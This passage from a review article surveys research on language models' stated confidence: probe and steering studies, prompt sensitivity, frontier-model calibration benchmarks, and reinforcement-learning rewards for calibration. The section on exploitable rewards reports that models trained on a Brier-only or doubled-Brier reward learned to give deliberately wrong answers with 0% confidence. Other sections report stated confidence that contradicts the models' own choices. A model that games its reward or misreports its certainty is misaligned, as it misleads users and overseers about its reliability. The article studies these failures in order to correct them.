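The activations contained only modest information about correctness. A probe on Gemma's last token before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, similar to the 0.62 of the answer probability. The probe read the activations before the model had chosen an answer, and the questions were deliberately hard. Other settings can give better results, as the probes on mathematics did. But the result shows that a signal can strongly affect behaviour without being very accurate.

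### Confidence as a readiness to commit

Stated confidence is weakly linked to correctness, and Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it mainly reflects whether the model will give its answer rather than abstain. In this June 2026 study, eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know".

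Kumaran calculated how well the stated confidence predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The gap for the calibrated answer probability was close to zero. The stated-confidence gap was about the same in the four models that reason before answering and the four that do not.

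A positive gap can arise even when confidence is perfectly honest. Suppose Model B from the background section commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5. Its confidence then predicts whether it commits with an AUROC of 1.00, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.92. The gap is 0.08 because the model acts on its confidence and some uncertain answers turn out right or wrong by chance.

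Kumaran addresses this objection with a further test. For the four models that answer without reasoning, he removed from the stated confidence the part that the answer probability could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted whether the model would commit (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49). He also removed from the answer probability the part that stated confidence could predict, and that remainder predicted both correctness (AUROC 0.69) and whether the model would commit (0.63).

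The test works only if the answer probability contains nearly all the information that stated confidence gives about whether an answer is correct. This is plausible for the models without reasoning, where the answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases that Kumaran could compare, so the answer probability is a poor reference for those models.

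Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. They used activations from just after the answer, before the model was told it could withdraw that answer. One probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withdraw the answer, and another predicted with an AUROC of 0.66 whether the answer was correct. Some gap between the scores is expected, because the network itself produces the decision, while correctness depends on facts outside it. The two probes also relied on almost entirely unrelated directions in the activations, which is stronger evidence that the signals differ.

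Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of the answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this part affects the decision to abstain. Steering along the part specific to the answer probability also changed how often it abstained, which suggests that the model uses both signals. He did not repeat this test in Gemma 3 27B, where the two original directions were too similar to separate.

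A model's readiness to commit to an answer contains some information about whether the answer is right. In every combination of model and question set, models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But a stated confidence of 90% may be closer to a measure of that readiness than to the chance of being right, so a user who reads it as a 90% chance may be misled.

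### Asking in another way

If the number measured a stable quantity, different ways of asking should give similar results. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by asking for confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

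Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of at least 0.60 as the standard for agreement. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice.

In the third format, a model with a chance p of being right scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, so answering gives a better score than declining only when p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet declined to answer in 26.8% of those cases, contradicting their stated confidence. Because most of the stated confidences were so high, they varied little, which makes any correlation with them hard to detect. The models were also small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

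The expected calibration error (ECE) was low despite the problem. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each of the three signals and compared them on 842 questions for which all three were available. In the table, resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates answers with different chances of being right, so higher is better.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
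|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from the labels | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Like Model A's confidence, it stayed close to the average accuracy and poorly separated right answers from wrong ones.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the opposite, with stated confidence separating correct answers from errors better than agreement between samples did. On 100 trivia questions, the stated confidence of two models had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Agreement with three samples is also a coarser signal than agreement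 with ten, because it can take only a few values. Still, sampling has a real weakness, since all the samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight.

Meyer and colleagues also used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers. The scores shifted by an average of 0.04 to 0.08. These shifts would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions made by a system that accepts answers with scores above 0.8.

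Zhang and colleagues added criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, and all three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the answer probability. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly help. Removing the request for a confidence score did not change accuracy and had little effect on the answer probabilities, so the request does not seem to disturb the internal signal.

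### Current frontier models

The quality of stated confidence varies widely among the strongest commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

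Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions. It would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time, so its stated confidence did distinguish between cases. However, some cases were easy to distinguish because a quarter of the questions were about things nobody could know without special access, such as the past colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the top confidence band. Its stated confidence in that band averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

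Which models are best calibrated also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median expected calibration errors between 0.066 and 0.075, lower than those of the other 16 language models. But in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used police reports of car crashes, GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated, while Fable 5.1 overstated how common the recorded features were. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be well calibrated on another.

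The hardest test used unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, counted 87 that were clearly stated and still open. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by stating 10% every time.

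Its probabilities still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes this ranking is uncertain, but a mathematician with limited time would have been wise to start with the conjectures the model rated highest. The model was predicting its success on future attempts, which may be harder to judge than an answer it has already written.

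All five frontier tests compare stated confidence with correctness, and none examines the models' activations. The causal experiments used Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models have the access to repeat the swap and steering experiments and test whether their models' stated confidence has a similar source.

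## Training language models to report their confidence

Training noise affects a language model's confidence only indirectly, through the weights. Engineers can also train the model's stated confidence directly, using reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, gives a number for its confidence, and receives a reward that depends on both. Training then makes highly rewarded replies more likely.

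### Why a reward for right answers favours guessing

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Like most benchmarks, it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers, and proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. The reward also ignores any confidence the model states, so it doesn't penalize a model for always claiming to be 100% confident.

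They found right-or-wrong grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a chance p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is above t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried such scoring on four frontier models with 4,326 short factual questions in a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a simple check, having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the question included a stated one-point penalty for errors,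 the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the announced penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

### Why a Brier reward favours honesty

Suppose the model states a confidence q, its answer has a chance p of being right, and the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign. Splitting the score as in the section on decisions gives an average reward of

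−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is highest when q = p, so stating the true probability earns the most.

This reward has a loophole if engineers use it alone. With q = p, the average is −p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 as well as at p = 1. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The average reward becomes

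p² − (q − p)²

The first term rewards giving the answer most likely to be right, and the second rewards stating an honest confidence in it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average and stating 90% scores 0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

Like the Brier score, the reward also improves when a model tells cases apart. Model A from the background section would receive 0.64 per case and Model B 0.74.

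### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make some hard to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence level. The researchers then tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, maths, common sense and science. In the table, each arrow points from the HotpotQA result to the average on the six unfamiliar sets.

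| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% → 53.3% | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% → 56.2% | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

Training with a reward for right answers produced a model whose stated confidence was useless. Its ECE was 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence, and its AUROC was no better than chance.

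RLCR's AUROC was well above chance, so the model tended to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones rather than simply lowering its confidence in everything. On the unfamiliar questions, the AUROC did not fall much, but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

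The ranking transferred less well after training on maths problems instead. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects. The separate confidence model did better on maths (0.78) but worse elsewhere (0.55).

The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

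### Rewards that a model can exploit

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models really learn to give wrong answers on purpose when the reward allows it. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, after training on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
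|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers + twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR partly restores the loophole. An honest answer then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so a deliberate error with 0% confidence earns more. Consistent with this, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which some users might welcome on hard questions, though nobody had asked for it.

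The theory shows which rewards a model can exploit, but not when the model will exploit them. The doubled Brier term barely affected accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced accuracy to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues also prove that RLCR and the exams with confidence targets belong to the same family. RLCR is equivalent to grading one answer against every target t from 0 to 1, with each target weighted by 2(1 − t) and the model answering only where t is below its stated confidence q. A right answer then earns 2q − q², which equals the RLCR reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q², as it does under RLCR. Other weights penalize overconfidence more or less than underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned toward whichever error was penalized less.

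Another approach is to train reasoning and confidence with separate objectives. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this improved calibration in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters without reducing accuracy.

### Early work on models predicting their own correctness

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had already found the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired GPT-3's own answer with a confidence equal to GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. The table gives Brier scores.

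| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same confidence for every problem | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence transferred well to the first set, even though GPT-3 was far more accurate there than on the training problems. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving every problem the same confidence. The training labels were also crude. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could be trained to state low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100 because it usually got two-digit multiplication wrong.

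Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After the models were trained on trivia, their predictions helped to separate the maths, code and story-completion questions they could answer from those they could not, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

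They also tested whether the models had learned about themselves or only about which questions are hard, by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge on top of a general sense of difficulty.

Since then, engineers have learned to train the answer and the stated confidence together, using a reward based on each answer rather than on an average for each type of problem. The transfer problem remains, as RLCR's results show. Researchers have begun to explain it with newer experiments on what a model's confidence tracks after training.

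### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The study used MMLU-Pro, medical exam questions and computer-generated arithmetic. Two of these each had a 4-option and a 10-option version, making five datasets. The models answered without written reasoning so that the results would depend mainly on what they could recall.

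For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is right and 0.01 if another option is.

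They then added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe on its last layer. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options, before any answer was given. The test questions came from topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology for the medical set.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a verbal report, since activations can carry information about correctness even in models without such training. Fitting a probe to the original models would show how much.

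The most informative results compare the trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, plotting confidence against accuracy gave a U shape. Confidence was high on questions the model consistently answered correctly, lower where its answers varied, and high again on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. Confidence rose almost linearly with consistency. The model had learned to predict how consistently it would answer, so its confidence could identify questions where its answers varied but not those where it was consistently wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower than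 that on many questions.

On arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the training and test questions were. The test problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included multiplications by larger numbers as well as additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers.

To check this explanation, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the models. A positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

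| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models' reported confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on other subjects. The further a question was from the training data, the more confidence shifted from following accuracy to following consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

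The models learned to follow consistency early in training. Later they learned to predict their accuracy on the medical and MMLU-Pro training questions almost perfectly, but this ability did not carry over to the test topics.

Consistency is easy to calculate from the probabilities of the answer options, so a probe on the last layer might simply be doing that. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy much more closely than consistency, but with the new probe it no longer did.

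The arithmetic result may depend on how easy the subject is to learn, as well as on its distance from the training data. To recognise that a firm answer is wrong, the trained model needs either the right answer or a pattern in its past errors. Arithmetic follows rules that the model could learn from 108,000 examples, whereas it learns few facts about eyes from questions about surgery. A test on a new subject with equally simple rules could help to separate the two factors. The models were also small, and the results may differ for models that reason before they answer.

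### Training a small model to state its consistency

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to put a better signal into the stated number itself. The model was Gemma 3 4B, which initially gave close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. The procedure, which Cacioli registered before running the experiment, had four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions.
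2. Turn the number of correct answers into a target, from 5% confidence for none to 95% for ten.
3. Keep only the questions whose most common answer was correct.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that answer and state the target confidence.

The attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

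The third step had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model usually got a question right either ten times out of ten or never, so most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%. The model could easily fit these targets by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then put the 893 excluded questions back and trained again, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each question with its own target. But accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model had learned little more than two levels of confidence. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Both levels were therefore off by about 17 or 18 percentage points.

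This is moderate evidence that a small model can learn to flag its likely errors in words. The shuffled control and the new test questions support it, and the explanation for the first failure is convincing. But Cacioli chose the change after seeing that failure, and the result comes from one model and one training run. On MMLU exam questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on them rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed, so this is weak evidence that the model answered better.

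The study also shows less about self-consistency than its title suggests. The targets were the model's measured accuracy on each question, which can only be calculated with an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% even though its answers were consistent. The ten-sample signal's near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 also depends on the answer key, and a user with a new question could not calculate that signal. A fairer comparison is with a probe on the original model's activations, which reached 0.837 at the best of six positions. The model's stated confidence after training still left out some of the information in those activations.

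Reinforcement learning is also limited when a model states only a few different confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after RLCR, models tend to state the same few values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this to the numbers a model tends to state before the training starts. A model that almost always says 95% rarely says 40%, so there are few chances to reward it for saying 40% when that would have been better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* avoids the problem by reading confidence from the model's output probabilities, which training can adjust directly.

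### Does following consistency count as self-knowledge?

One answer is that the reported uncertainty is honest when it reflects the consistency of the model's own answers. The trained models in the study by Yax and colleagues could estimate this consistency before answering, even on subjects outside their training. Yax and colleagues call this first-person metacognition. Confidence that tracks accuracy on familiar questions is closer to third-person metacognition, since an outside observer could learn from past results which topics a model is good at. A model also has no access to the truth apart from what it has learned. If it has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, both may produce the same internal signal. Human confidence may work similarly. In a 2021 perception experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, people's confidence tracked their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

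The other answer is that being able to predict one's answer differs from knowing whether it is correct. A person who would give the same wrong date every time can predict that answer perfectly and still be unaware of the mistake. An outsider can also measure a model's consistency by asking the same question ten times, so this knowledge need not be private to the model. A stronger test would train a second model to predict the first one's consistency from the questions alone. If the first model predicted its own consistency better, it would be using information that the questions do not contain. The comparison by Kadavath and colleagues offers some support for this, but it tested predictions of correctness rather than consistency, and the effect was small.

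Confidence that tracks how consistently a model answers is only partly honest uncertainty, because it falls when the answers vary but stays high when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Training can also change how consistent a model's answers are. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each question and rewards right answers for agreeing with one another and wrong answers for disagreeing. Compared with models without this training, this lowered the average ECE on four datasets by up to 57% and raised the average AUROC by up to 12%, and the benefits extended to unfamiliar datasets. If wrong answers become less consistent, confidence based on consistency tracks accuracy more closely.
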